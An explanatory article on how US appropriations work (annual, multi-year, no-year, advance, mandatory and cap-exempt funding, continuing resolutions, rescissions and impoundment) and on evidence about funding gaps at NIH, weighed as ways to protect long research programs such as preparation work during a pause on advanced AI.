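# Multi-year, no-year and mandatory appropriations as protection for long research programs

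## How does the US government fund research one year at a time?

The United States government funds research mainly through appropriations, which are laws that let an agency commit federal money to a stated purpose. Most appropriations cover a single fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September, so a longer research program usually has to seek new money every year. Congress can avoid the yearly vote by letting money last for several years or indefinitely, enacting it ahead of time, providing it outside the annual bills, or exempting it from spending limits. Research programs have relied on all of these methods, but in 2025 and 2026 Congress and the president cancelled or redirected some of the money that people had thought safe.

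Saturno and Lynch (2022), in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's research service, trace the custom of one-year appropriations back to the First Congress and point out that the Constitution does not require it. The Constitution requires only that money leave the Treasury as a consequence of "Appropriations made by Law".

Under annual appropriations, Congress has to fund a ten-year program ten times. If the program runs from 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2037, voters will elect a new House and about a third of the Senate five times during it, and a president three times (twice if the program starts two years later). Any of those elections can bring in people who never wanted the program.

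This particularly worries people who propose pausing or slowing the development of advanced AI. A pause is useful only if people spend it preparing, by doing research and building the testing capacity and institutions meant to make later AI development safe. If Congress cuts that work in year three, the pause may end with the preparation half done, or the restrictions may stay in place while nobody produces the evidence that would justify lifting them. Political attention is also likely to peak when the pause begins. If the pause works, legislators may have few recent scares by year six to remind them why they are paying for it. This is the argument for committing the money at the start, while a majority supports it.

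### One grant, from authorization to outlay

In a hypothetical but typical case, a university laboratory wins a five-year grant worth $500,000 a year from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The first year's money has to pass through five stages.

Funding starts with an authorization, a law that sets up a program or suggests a funding level but provides no money. Authorizations still matter when the House debates a spending bill. Saturno and Lynch explain that the House Rules Committee generally expects floor amendments to fund only activities that an earlier law authorized, with exceptions for public works and other ongoing projects. But a laboratory cannot spend money that has only been authorized, and Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing.

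The appropriation comes next. Work on the president's budget proposal begins about 18 months before the fiscal year starts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025). For the fiscal year starting in October 2026, that was the spring of 2025. Agencies send their requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, about 13 months before the fiscal year starts, and OMB responds with the amounts it will support. The proposal is due in Congress on the first Monday of February, but Congress can ignore it. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee has twelve subcommittees, each responsible for one annual bill. NIH's money is in the bill for labor, health and education.

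In that bill, Congress typically gives each budget account a lump sum, sometimes with amounts set aside for particular items. The bill will not mention the laboratory. The committees put more detailed requests in a written report that accompanies the bill. Agencies tend to follow the report, though it generally does not bind them.

Once the bill is law, OMB, the president's budget office, apportions the money by releasing it to the agency in portions, often one for each quarter. The Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from committing money they do not have, requires this step with some exceptions. Apportionment helps keep an agency from running out of money before the fiscal year ends, but it also means the agency must usually wait for OMB to release money that Congress has already appropriated.

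NIH can then sign the award, which creates an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The actual payments, called outlays, follow as the laboratory pays its staff and buys equipment, and some may come well after the fiscal year has ended. Budget analysts call the speed at which appropriated money is paid out the spendout rate. It varies a lot between activities, from salaries, which are paid quickly, to buildings, which can take years.

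NIH has traditionally committed one year of a grant at a time and made the later years depend on later appropriations. A laboratory with a five-year, $2.5 million grant therefore has a commitment for the first year's $500,000 and something closer to an expectation for the other four years. NIH could instead commit all five years from one year's budget, which is called up-front grant funding. The laboratory would be more secure, but each grant would use five times as much of that year's money, leaving less for other applicants.

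### When the year begins without a budget

Congress rarely finishes its bills by 1 October, the date the path above assumes. When it misses the date, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running for a set period, usually at a rate tied to the previous year's funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) lists at least one stopgap in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025. The last year without any was fiscal 1997. Since then, part or all of the government has run on stopgaps for an average of 118 days a year before Congress completed its work. In fiscal 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025, Congress never completed most of the regular bills, and a stopgap covered the whole year.

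A stopgap disrupts new programs much more than established ones. The standard terms forbid agencies to start any activity that had no funding in the previous year. They also typically keep agencies from awarding new grants that would limit Congress's choices before it settles the full-year total. An established program can continue at roughly last year's pace, though its funding by summer is uncertain, while a program that Congress set up in August may have to wait until winter or later for any money. However, agencies can sometimes start new activities with money from earlier years that is still available, which is a useful exception for long-term work.

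Congress can also write exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, into a stopgap. An anomaly can raise a program's funding rate or change what it may do with the money. To get one, a program needs someone in Congress to argue for it when hundreds of others also want exceptions.

If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a stopgap, the resulting funding gap may force the affected agencies to shut down much of their work. They generally cannot make new commitments or payments until Congress restores funding. A laboratory with a signed grant may be able to keep working for a while, but the staff who review proposals and approve new awards may be on furlough.

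Fiscal 2026 was a fairly typical year for late funding. The bills that fund the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy's research became law on 23 January 2026, after 114 days of the fiscal year had passed (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). Agencies under six other bills then shut down. The shutdown ended on 3 February, when Congress funded everything except the Department of Homeland Security for the full year (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). That department lost its funding again on 14 February and did not get it back until 30 April.

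Appropriations for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, are running later still. Congress passed a stopgap before the October deadline, with the Senate voting on 8 August and the House following by 370 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. The law keeps agencies open through 11 December. But the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its bills only on 16 November, more than six weeks into the year they were meant to fund. By the end of that month, Trapnell reported, neither chamber had finished work on the twelve bills. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee, said he wasn't hearing anyone talk about finishing them before February or March.

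As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not agreed on how to fund the government after 11 December. Negotiators had ended the weekend of 5 and 6 December without a deal (Cohen 2026, *BGOV Budget*). Senate leaders wanted a large year-end package combining stopgap funding into early 2027 with a defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. House leaders preferred something narrower. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the two sides could agree in time.

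The House version, published on 8 December as *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. It includes full-year funding for only two of the twelve appropriations bills, one for Congress and the other for military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy's laboratories would spend 170 days on the stopgap, nearly half the fiscal year.

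The anomalies in the House text illustrate who gets exceptions. One would add money for Columbia-class submarines at an annual rate of about $8.1 billion. Another would let NASA use certain existing funds for a wider range of lunar work, including repurposing parts of Gateway, its planned space station near the Moon.

### Mandatory money, spending caps and expiry dates

Everything described so far is discretionary spending, which Congress controls through the annual appropriations acts. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security and Medicare benefits, comes from other laws and does not need a yearly vote. It continues if Congress misses the October deadline, though a shutdown can still affect the staff who administer it. Most federal research is discretionary, but Congress has occasionally given a research program a mandatory appropriation, which is attractive for a ten-year plan because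 the funding does not have to be renewed each year.

Discretionary programs also compete with one another for limited funds. In some years a law caps total discretionary spending, as the Budget Control Act of 2011 did for the following decade and the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 did for fiscal 2024 and 2025. If appropriations exceed such a cap, the law triggers sequestration, an automatic cut spread across the programs under it. Even without a statutory cap, Congress's own budget process limits what its committees can spend. Under either kind of limit, a new research program can have plenty of supporters and still fail, because its money has to come from other programs. A cap-exempt appropriation doesn't count toward the limit, but Congress still has to vote for it every year.

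A few words in the law also set an appropriation's period of availability, the time during which an agency may make new obligations from it. For example, the first paragraph of the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft science and commerce bill for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would give a trade agency $590 million, "of which $102,000,000 shall remain available until September 30, 2028". The agency would have two years to commit that $102 million and would have to commit the rest by 30 September 2027.

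When the period ends, the money expires and the agency can no longer make new commitments with it. Federal law (title 31 of the US Code) keeps the expired account open for five more years, during which the agency can pay bills on commitments it has already made and adjust their amounts. The Treasury then closes the account and cancels whatever is left. For example, if NIH signs the laboratory's award on 29 September 2027 with one-year money, it can keep paying the laboratory from that account until 30 September 2032. If NIH has not signed by midnight on 30 September 2027, the laboratory gets nothing from that year's appropriation.

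If an agency cancels a grant after the original appropriation has expired, it generally cannot use the freed money for a new grant to someone else.

### Four ways a program loses money

Congress can provide less by cutting the program's line, holding it flat while costs rise, or leaving it out. Opponents of a program have an easier job than its supporters, because a one-year appropriation ends by itself and supporters need a new law every year.

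Congress can pass a rescission, a law that cancels money it has already provided. Both chambers have to agree and the president has to sign, unless Congress overrides a veto. The Appropriations Committees that write the spending bills also have jurisdiction over rescissions, and they can put one in the same bill as next year's money. The easiest money to cancel is the unobligated balance, the part that the agency has not yet committed. A program that receives ten years of money on its first day will start with a very large unobligated balance.

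The executive branch can withhold a program's money, which is called impoundment, without any vote in Congress. According to Saturno and Lynch, the executive is generally prohibited from spending less than Congress appropriated, but the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows the president to delay some spending temporarily and to ask Congress to cancel it permanently. In practice, OMB can slow or stop money at the apportionment stage, before the agency can commit it, and a laboratory waiting for its award can do little to force its release.

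An account can also reach its end date with money still in it, without anyone deciding that it should. An agency may have hired too slowly, or received its full-year appropriation in March and run out of time to review proposals by September. Delay by the executive branch can have the same result. If OMB holds back one-year money until the last weeks of September, the agency may be unable to commit it before it expires, and a pocket rescission uses this timing.

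## What do multi-year, no-year, advance and mandatory appropriations each change?

Most of the devices that protect long programs consist of a few words in a law, and Congress can combine several in one account. With any of them, the agency generally still has to wait for OMB to release the money.

### Multi-year and no-year money

A multi-year appropriation has a later end date than usual, such as "to remain available until September 30, 2028" in an act for fiscal 2027. This gives the agency longer to commit money Congress has already provided, but Congress still has to vote for new money every year. The extra time matters most when the budget is late. An agency whose bill became law on 23 January 2026 had about eight months to commit one-year money and about 20 months to commit two-year money. An agency can also keep paying people from leftover multi-year money during a shutdown.

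A no-year appropriation has the words "to remain available until expended" and no deadline. Under title 31 of the US Code, the Treasury closes such an account only if nobody has paid anything from it for two fiscal years in a row and the agency head or the president decides that its purpose has been carried out. A program that starts slowly therefore keeps its money. A pocket rescission doesn't work against no-year money because it depends on an expiry date, though a president can still try to withhold the money in other ways. However, a slow program builds up a large unobligated balance, which Congress can cancel.

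House precedents generally bar no-year money from a spending bill unless existing law permits it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* (2019) explains. If a new program will need no-year money, its authorization should include that permission.

Research agencies get quite different terms. The two big spending acts for fiscal 2024 show the usual pattern:

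- NIH's institutes had one year to commit their research money, although NIH's buildings account had longer.
- NSF's main research account, NASA's science account and the Defense Department's research accounts had two years.
- The Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds physics research and many of the national laboratories, could keep its money until expended.

The full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 generally continued the 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). The difference between one-year and no-year money matters when Congress settles a budget late, as it did for fiscal 2026, when NIH's budget was not settled until 3 February. With one-year money, NIH would have just under eight months to review proposals and sign awards. An office with no-year money could carry over whatever it had not committed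 by the end of September.

### Advance appropriations

An advance appropriation is money that Congress provides in one year's act but that becomes available in a later fiscal year. Congress first used advance appropriations in 1962, for airport construction grants. In the act for fiscal 2019, it gave the medical facilities account of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about $6.1 billion that "shall become available on October 1, 2019", the first day of fiscal 2020. VA could count on that money whether or not Congress finished the fiscal 2020 budget on time.

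Congress chooses an appropriation's start date and end date separately. It let VA keep $250 million of the $6.1 billion for a second year, and it could have made the whole amount no-year money. Most advances cover the next fiscal year. Some, such as federal payments to states for foster care, cover only the first quarter of a fiscal year, which is shorter than the typical budget delay. Congress funded public broadcasting two years ahead until it cancelled the advance in 2025.

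Advance appropriations are easy to confuse with forward funding, which becomes available late in the current fiscal year, usually on 1 July. Congress uses forward funding for education and job-training programs that must commit money over the summer.

If Congress does nothing after enacting an advance appropriation, the money becomes available on the scheduled date, but no further funding follows. A program with a one-year advance gets about a year's notice of a cut. That is enough time to wind down experiments properly or find staff other jobs, but it falls far short of a ten-year guarantee.

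Congress can also reduce an advance after enacting it. The Congressional Research Service works through federal rental assistance for fiscal 2012. An earlier act had provided a $4 billion advance for 1 October 2011. The regular act for fiscal 2012 then added $14.914 billion and rescinded $650 million of the advance:

$4.000 billion + $14.914 billion − $0.650 billion = $18.264 billion

The regular act became law in November 2011, a few weeks after the advance became available, but Congress can also cut an advance before its start date. The rescission made little difference to this program because it received almost $15 billion in the same act, but a program funded only by the advance would have lost 16 percent of its budget.

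Veterans' health care is a much larger example. Congress had advanced $131.44 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-161* (2025). The White House then asked Congress to cancel $15.9 billion of the advance for medical services and $610 million of that for medical support. The final act left the Veterans Health Administration with $116.03 billion, about $15.4 billion less than the advance, so Congress must have taken back a large part of it. Veterans' care did not shrink by that much, because the same act put $52.68 billion into a separate fund for care related to toxic exposures. Still, the advance did not guarantee the amount, even for a group as politically popular as veterans.

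### Why Congress limits advances

Congress's scorekeepers count money in the first fiscal year an agency can commit it. Suppose Congress wants to vote once to give a program $1 billion a year for ten years. If it provides $10 billion in no-year money, all $10 billion counts toward the first year's spending limit. If it provides $1 billion now and advance appropriations of $1 billion for each of the next nine years, only $1 billion counts toward each year's limit.

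The second version looks much cheaper when Congress votes on it, but later Congresses would each start with $1 billion less to allocate. During the 1990s, when statutory caps limited discretionary spending, Congress could use advance appropriations to promise money without exceeding the current year's cap. Some observers worried that growing use of them would tie up future budgets.

Congress responded in its budget resolution for fiscal 2001, which limited advances to $23.5 billion. The Senate's version also targeted money for years beyond the next one. Later limits allowed advances only for listed accounts and treated veterans' health care separately. For fiscal 2020, the House allowed up to $28.852 billion for accounts on its general list and $75.551 billion for veterans' accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations for the Indian Health Service* (2020).

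Under rules like these, a new research program would need a place on the list, and nine years of advances would also need an exception. Both are possible, because the rules take effect only if a member objects, and the House can waive them by majority vote when it sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, waiving the 2001 rule required the votes of three-fifths of the members.

Supporters of advance appropriations mostly argue that they let agencies plan. Alaska Native health facilities, for example, buy heating oil in bulk and bring it in by barge before winter. Under stopgap funding they can't commit to the bulk purchase and have to fly fuel in later at a higher price. VA told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that advances had helped it hire staff. They also let VA buy supplies such as vaccines in larger, cheaper lots. A laboratory recruiting scientists or ordering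 equipment would probably see similar benefits.

One argument for yearly control is that costs are hard to forecast far ahead. VA prepared its fiscal 2027 health estimates between May and July 2024, using data from 2023. The Indian Health Service, which provides care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, faced an unexpected expense in 2016, when a court decision led it to conclude that it had to pay the full reasonable cost of certain tribal leases. By early 2020, it estimated that cost at $101 million.

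VA corrects for bad forecasts by asking Congress for more money each year, which budget staff call a "second bite". For fiscal 2026, Congress added $5.85 billion to the $227.24 billion it had already advanced for disability compensation and pensions. Congress does not have to add money, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the Indian Health Service, whose budget has generally fallen short of the need for care, could not expect it to.

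Forecasting should be less of a problem for research than for health care, because an agency can adjust the number of grants to the money it has, while a hospital can't control how many people get sick. The argument about control is harder to answer, because the annual vote is one of the main ways Congress oversees agencies, and research priorities can change a lot in a few years. A legislator who thinks a program has gone wrong has good reason to want another vote on it.

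### Mandatory money with an end date

A mandatory appropriation usually provides a sum "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated" for specified years. Opponents have to pass a new law to stop the money during those years, and supporters have to pass one to continue it afterward.

The Special Diabetes Program for Indians has been funded this way since 1997. It received $150 million a year for more than two decades, with no increase for inflation, before rising to $160 million in fiscal 2024. Congress has often renewed it for short periods. In early 2020, for example, its money ran only until 22 May. When the program reached another deadline at the end of September 2025, the Indian Health Service had to run it on unobligated balances. Locklear (2025), in *Written Testimony of Mr. Anthony (A.C.) Locklear II*, told a Senate committee that the repeated short renewals made it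 hard to keep skilled staff and plan ahead. Locklear runs the National Indian Health Board, which represents tribes on health policy and wants permanent funding for the program.

The law can also classify money as mandatory and still leave Congress to provide it through the annual acts. VA's toxic exposures fund works this way. A 2022 law created the fund with $500 million that VA could commit until September 2024. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 added $20.27 billion for fiscal 2024 and $24.46 billion for fiscal 2025, with five years to commit each amount. Congress then used annual acts to add no-year money, providing $6 billion for fiscal 2025 and $52.68 billion for fiscal 2026. The White House asked for an advance of $51.74 billion for fiscal 2027, but Congress did not provide it. Although the fund has been classified as mandatory throughout, its supporters have had to go back to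 Congress repeatedly.

The fund can pay for research, but VA allotted only $59 million of the $24.46 billion for fiscal 2025 to medical research.

Mandatory money does not count toward caps on discretionary spending, but pay-as-you-go rules are meant to make Congress offset the cost of new mandatory spending. Sequestration can also cut mandatory programs unless a law exempts them. Congress exempted the toxic exposures fund, and a research program would need the same exemption to be protected. Congress can also schedule several years of money in a law outside the annual appropriations bills, as it did for semiconductor research in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

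### Cap-exempt money

An exemption from a spending cap provides no money by itself, but it spares a program from competing with others under the same cap.

*Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* (Lynch, 2019) describes how this worked under the caps that began in fiscal 2012. Congress marked an amount as, for example, "designated by the Congress as being for an emergency requirement", and OMB then raised the cap to make room for it. Congress exempted about $891 billion from the caps in this way from fiscal 2012 to 2018. War spending made up 73 percent of the total and emergencies 20 percent.

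For both kinds, the president had to designate the money as well. Congress usually required the president to designate all such amounts in an act or none of them. In principle, that stops a president from singling out one program, but it still lets the president decide, after signing the bill, whether to designate the money.

Other exemptions were smaller and came with conditions. In fiscal 2018, Congress provided $745 million to fight health care fraud. The first $311 million counted toward the cap, and only the remaining $434 million was exempt. This kind of rule keeps Congress from moving a program's existing budget outside the cap and using the freed room for something else.

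The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted certain medical research money from statutory spending caps through fiscal 2026, but NIH could not use the money until Congress appropriated it each year. The caps in force when the act passed ran only through fiscal 2021, and the exemption matters much less in years without caps.

### The devices compared

An ordinary one-year appropriation is included for comparison. "Congress" here means both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

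| Device | Typical wording | Who must act for money to arrive | If Congress does nothing more | When the money lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | Usually no end date, so the act's fiscal year applies | Congress, every year | No new money | 30 September of that year |
| Multi-year | "to remain available until September 30, 2028" | Congress, every time it adds money | No new money, but the agency can commit what is left | On the stated date |
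| No-year | "to remain available until expended" | Congress, every time it adds money | No new money, but the agency can commit what is left | No set date |
| Advance | "shall become available on October 1, 2019" | Congress, usually a year ahead | The advance arrives, with nothing after it | Depends on the act; can be one-year, multi-year or no-year |
| Mandatory with an end date | "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated", for listed years | Congress, once, unless the law leaves the amounts to annual acts | Money arrives until the last listed year | Depends on the law |
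| Cap-exempt | "designated by the Congress as being for an emergency requirement" | Congress, every year; for emergency money, the president must also designate it | No money, and the exemption goes unused | Depends on the act |

### Veterans' health care and the Indian Health Service in shutdowns

VA's main medical accounts have received advance appropriations for more than a decade, under a 2009 law that Congress passed to protect veterans' care from funding lapses. During the October 2013 shutdown, VA furloughed nearly 10,000 people, according to *VA Could Furlough 15,000 Employees in Government Shutdown, Plan Shows* (2015). About 7,000 worked on benefits and 3,000 on information technology. Officials said the furloughs slowed their progress on a backlog of disability claims.

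The 2025 shutdown, which lasted 42 days from 1 October to 11 November, followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. The Center Square's *VA prepares for potential government shutdown* reported that 403,159 VA health employees could keep working, funded by advance, multi-year or leftover money. Three weeks in, VA Secretary Doug Collins said the health system was working normally (GovCIO Media's *VA Secretary Touts Shutdown Resilience, Warns of Benefits Strain* (2025)).

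The rest of the department had more trouble. By 22 October, about 30,000 employees were on furlough, nearly double the number in VA's plan, according to Nextgov's *Shutdown is 'holding my veterans hostage,' VA chief says* (2025). They included most of the benefits and cemetery staff. VA also closed a hotline for education benefits, leaving more than 900,000 veterans without that help (Fox News' *Nearly 37,000 VA employees furloughed or working without pay amid government shutdown*).

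Disability payments continued throughout. The accounts that pay veterans' benefits receive advance appropriations, but the account that pays the benefits staff does not. A research agency could end up in the same position if Congress advanced its grant budget but not the salaries of the people who review proposals. VA's medical research account doesn't get an advance either.

The Indian Health Service is a better test, because it went through one long shutdown without advance appropriations and another with them. Before Congress gave it advances in 2022, it depended on annual appropriations, and between fiscal 1997 and early 2020 it received a full-year budget on time only once. Most of its care continued during the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, but its providers worked without pay. The staff who scheduled visits and processed referrals went home, and many tribes reported losing doctors to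 other health systems. Some tribal facilities ran out of medicines and other supplies.

On the first day of the 2025 shutdown, Smith (2025), the service's acting director, wrote to tribal leaders that $5.2 billion in advance appropriations was available and that all employees would be paid. Native News Online reported that the service furloughed none of its 14,801 staff under its shutdown plan. When remnants of Typhoon Halong flooded communities in western Alaska on 11 October, a tribal health organization had the funds to send help. After the shutdown, the National Indian Health Board's *Federal Shutdown Ends* reported that the service had maintained all its operations. The board had campaigned for advance appropriations and wants more of them, but Smith's letter supports its account of what stayed open.

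Advance appropriations did not cover six accounts, including construction, sanitation and electronic health records. The two largest of these, which reimburse tribes for overhead and leases, totaled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and Smith told tribes that those payments would stop until Congress passed a budget. The Office of Senator Schatz also warned that tribes might be unable to draw money that was legally available if the staff who release it were furloughed. Advances also did not prevent job cuts. Locklear told senators that layoffs and hiring freezes across the health department in 2025 had driven experienced clinicians out of the Indian health system.

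Hospitals would have stayed open in both shutdowns even without advances, because federal law lets agencies continue work that protects life or property. For them, the main benefit of an advance is that staff get paid and supplies keep arriving. Most research does not qualify for that exception, so an advance could make a bigger difference to a laboratory than to a hospital. NIH, like the Indian Health Service, is part of HHS, but it had no comparable advance for its research in 2025. The HHS shutdown plan limited NIH to research and clinical work needed to protect human life or government property. Native News Online reported that NIH's research hospital would generally be unable to admit new patients unless medically necessary.

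## Does money that lasts longer than a year produce better research?

An advance appropriation could have kept NIH's grant reviews going through the 2025 shutdown, but it is harder to show that the research itself would have improved. The best evidence is indirect and comes from economists' studies of what agencies buy when their money is about to expire, and of what happens to laboratories when a grant arrives late.

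### The rush before money expires

Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney published the main study of expiring budgets in the *American Economic Review* in 2017. In the 2013 version, they examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, according to *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Agencies committed 8.7 percent of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times as much as in an average earlier week.

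Liebman and Mahoney tested whether the late surge in spending is wasteful, since a careful agency might hold some money back for emergencies and then buy useful things with whatever is left. They used agency chief information officers' quality ratings of 686 major information technology projects, together worth $130 billion. Projects from the last week of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than others to score below the median, Chicago Booth Review (2013) reported. Agencies have a reason to buy them anyway, because they lose any money they don't commit, and Congress may take leftover money as a sign that next year's budget can be smaller.

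Since 1992 the Justice Department has been able to carry over unused money, up to 4 percent of its annual appropriations, for information technology and related projects. It made only 3.4 percent of its technology purchases in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3 percent of its other purchases, which was much like the rest of the government. This is fairly good evidence that rollover reduces the rush, since the same department behaved differently when its money didn't expire. The evidence on quality is very thin, because only one of the department's 15 rated technology projects dated from the last week. That project got the highest rating of the 15, but a single project can do well for many reasons.

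Liebman and Mahoney also estimate, using a model, that 87 cents with rollover buys as much value as a dollar without it, and that an extra three months to spend the money provides 90 percent of the benefit. If that is roughly right, two-year money would solve most of this problem and no-year money would add little.

Grants may not follow the same pattern as contracts. An NIH application typically takes 8 to 20 months to be funded, and outside reviewers score it during that time, so an award signed in late September is not necessarily a hasty choice.

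### What a late grant does to a laboratory

NIH's standard research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, after which the laboratory can apply to renew it. Even when NIH approves the renewal, the new money sometimes arrives after the old money has run out. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used accounting records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with laboratories that had little or no gap. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the comparison, so the study measured the effect of delay, not of losing a grant. A little over 20 percent of the renewals had a gap of more than 30 days.

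Laboratories with only one R01 nearly stopped spending when its funding was interrupted. In the worst month, they spent 96 percent less than those whose single R01 was renewed on time, and they took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. From three months before expiry to a year after it, they spent 52 percent less. Some of the early difference probably arose because laboratories with timely renewals got permission to start spending ahead of schedule. In the month after expiry, the interrupted laboratories paid about 87 percent fewer people from their NIH grants. Interrupted laboratories with several R01s kept their spending steady but paid about 22 percent fewer people.

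These records don't show what a university pays from its own funds, so some of the people who disappeared from the grants may have kept their jobs. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed them through tax and earnings records. In laboratories with one R01, an interruption made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of these people appear to have left the country. Those who stayed and kept working earned 20 percent less than people from laboratories without a gap.

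The effect was largest for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whose chance of having no US job rose by 6.1 percentage points. Tham and colleagues found no such effect for faculty, or for anyone in laboratories with more than one R01. Funding gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving almost immediately. One laboratory head told Tham's team that a technician had taken another job by the time the money came through.

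The evidence that interruptions harm the science is weaker. In a larger sample of about 22,000 renewals, Tham found no detectable change in publications or citations after an interruption. Laboratories may use the gap to write up results, or universities may cover some of the cost. Publication counts may also be too crude to show any damage. In addition, NIH does not delay grants at random, and weaker projects may wait longer. However, the results on jobs and pay held up when Tham and colleagues adjusted for how many times a laboratory resubmitted its application. Overall, the evidence is strong that gaps drive out junior researchers, but not that they reduce the number of papers.

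A longer appropriation would prevent only some of these gaps, because they also depend on how each agency handles a late budget. In fiscal 1996, a year with two government shutdowns, more than 40 percent of the National Cancer Institute's renewals had a gap of over 30 days, compared with just over 10 percent at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another part of NIH. The infectious disease institute deliberately issues awards from stopgap money, while other institutes may wait to learn their full-year budget. Tham suggests multi-year appropriations as one remedy, but also urges agencies to consider that disrupting a project could do more harm than waiting for better projects does good.

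The most direct evidence that longer funding improves research comes from a private funder, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. According to Tham, an earlier study found that the institute's scientists were more likely than comparable NIH grantees to produce high-impact papers and to explore new directions. Their funding effectively runs longer than an R01, but they also get more freedom to change course, so the study does not show how much of the difference comes from the length of the funding.

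### The NIH doubling and the decline after it

A large increase can cause trouble too if it doesn't last. Between fiscal 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled NIH's budget from $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion, with increases of 14 to 16.5 percent every year. Over the next twelve years the budget grew by only about 12 percent, while the cost of biomedical research rose much faster. By 2015, NIH could buy 22.4 percent less research than in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Steady increases from 2016 nearly closed the gap by 2023, but it has since widened to an estimated 10.3 percent.

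In 2015 NIH still had about 30 percent more purchasing power than in 1998, before its budget doubled, but universities had hired people and started projects on the basis of a larger budget.

Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and makes five-year grants that cost $0.5 million a year each. It can support 200 grants at a time. If their start dates are evenly spread, 40 grants end each year and 40 new ones replace them. If the budget then doubles over five years, growing by about 15 percent a year, the funder can start about 70 grants in the first year and about 92 in the fifth. If the budget then stays at $200 million, money for new grants comes only from old ones that end. The 70 grants from the first year of growth have ended by the sixth year, so the funder can start only 70 that year, almost a quarter fewer than the year before, even though its budget hasn't been cut.

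The drop, made worse by inflation, comes just as the people who trained during the boom start looking for grants of their own. Someone who began a doctorate in 2003 might have been ready to run a laboratory in about 2013, after six years of study and four as a postdoctoral researcher. That year, automatic spending cuts helped leave NIH's purchasing power 21.7 percent below its peak.

NIH could do little to smooth this out, because it typically has only one year to commit its money. With longer-lasting appropriations, it could have saved part of each increase for later, although a large balance would have tempted Congress to take it back. AI preparation work could face a similar problem if Congress funds it generously at the start of a pause and then loses interest.

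### Paying for the whole grant at the start

An agency with one-year money can still protect a laboratory from later budgets by funding each grant in full up front, but it can start fewer new grants while it switches to this approach.

Take the funder with a flat $100 million budget again. When it pays for grants a year at a time, it has 160 older grants to continue each year at a total cost of $80 million. The remaining $20 million covers the first year of 40 new ones. If it pays for each new grant up front, the price of a new grant rises from $0.5 million to $2.5 million, and the same $20 million buys only eight. The next year, 120 of the older grants are still running and need $60 million, which leaves enough for 16 new ones. The changeover takes five years:

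| Year | Cost of continuing older grants | Left for new grants | New grants, paid up front | New grants, paid yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 million | $20 million | 8 | 40 |
| 2 | $60 million | $40 million | 16 | 40 |
| 3 | $40 million | $60 million | 24 | 40 |
| 4 | $20 million | $80 million | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | $0 | $100 million | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | | 120 | 200 |

From the fifth year on, the funder starts 40 grants a year as before, but it never gets back the 80 it skipped.

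In return, the funder protects its grants against a cut. If Congress ends the program after the fifth year, 160 unfinished grants lose their money under yearly payment, whereas 112 unfinished grants can run to completion if the funder has paid up front. Whether that protection is worth giving up 80 grants depends on how likely a large cut is.

The Treasury closes an account five years after the money in it expires, so an agency can't use one-year money to pay for a ten-year grant up front. It would need money with a longer period of availability.

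### How up-front funding spread at NIH

NIH has long paid for some grants this way, mostly small ones. In fiscal 2025 it adopted a policy of spending half of its money for new and competing research project grants on awards that it pays in full at the start. NIH argued that this would make its budget more flexible, because less of each year's appropriation would be committed to projects from earlier years. That is true once the changeover is complete. In the example, the funder can then spend all $100 million on new grants each year, instead of $20 million.

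The September deadline also played a part. From May through July 2025, NIH's grant commitments were running about 20 percent behind the previous year, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the association of US medical colleges. NIH then had to commit the rest of its money before it expired. Up-front funding uses up money quickly, and NIH relied on it in the last three months of the year. It did commit its full grant budget, but to fewer grants:

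| Fiscal year | All grant awards | Competitive awards | Up-front money for competing research project grants | Share of those grants paid up front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 64,000 | about 16,000 | $964 million | 10% |
| 2025 | just under 58,500 | about 13,000 | $2.1 billion | 25% |
| 2026 | about 56,600 | 15,680 | $1.9 billion | 22% |

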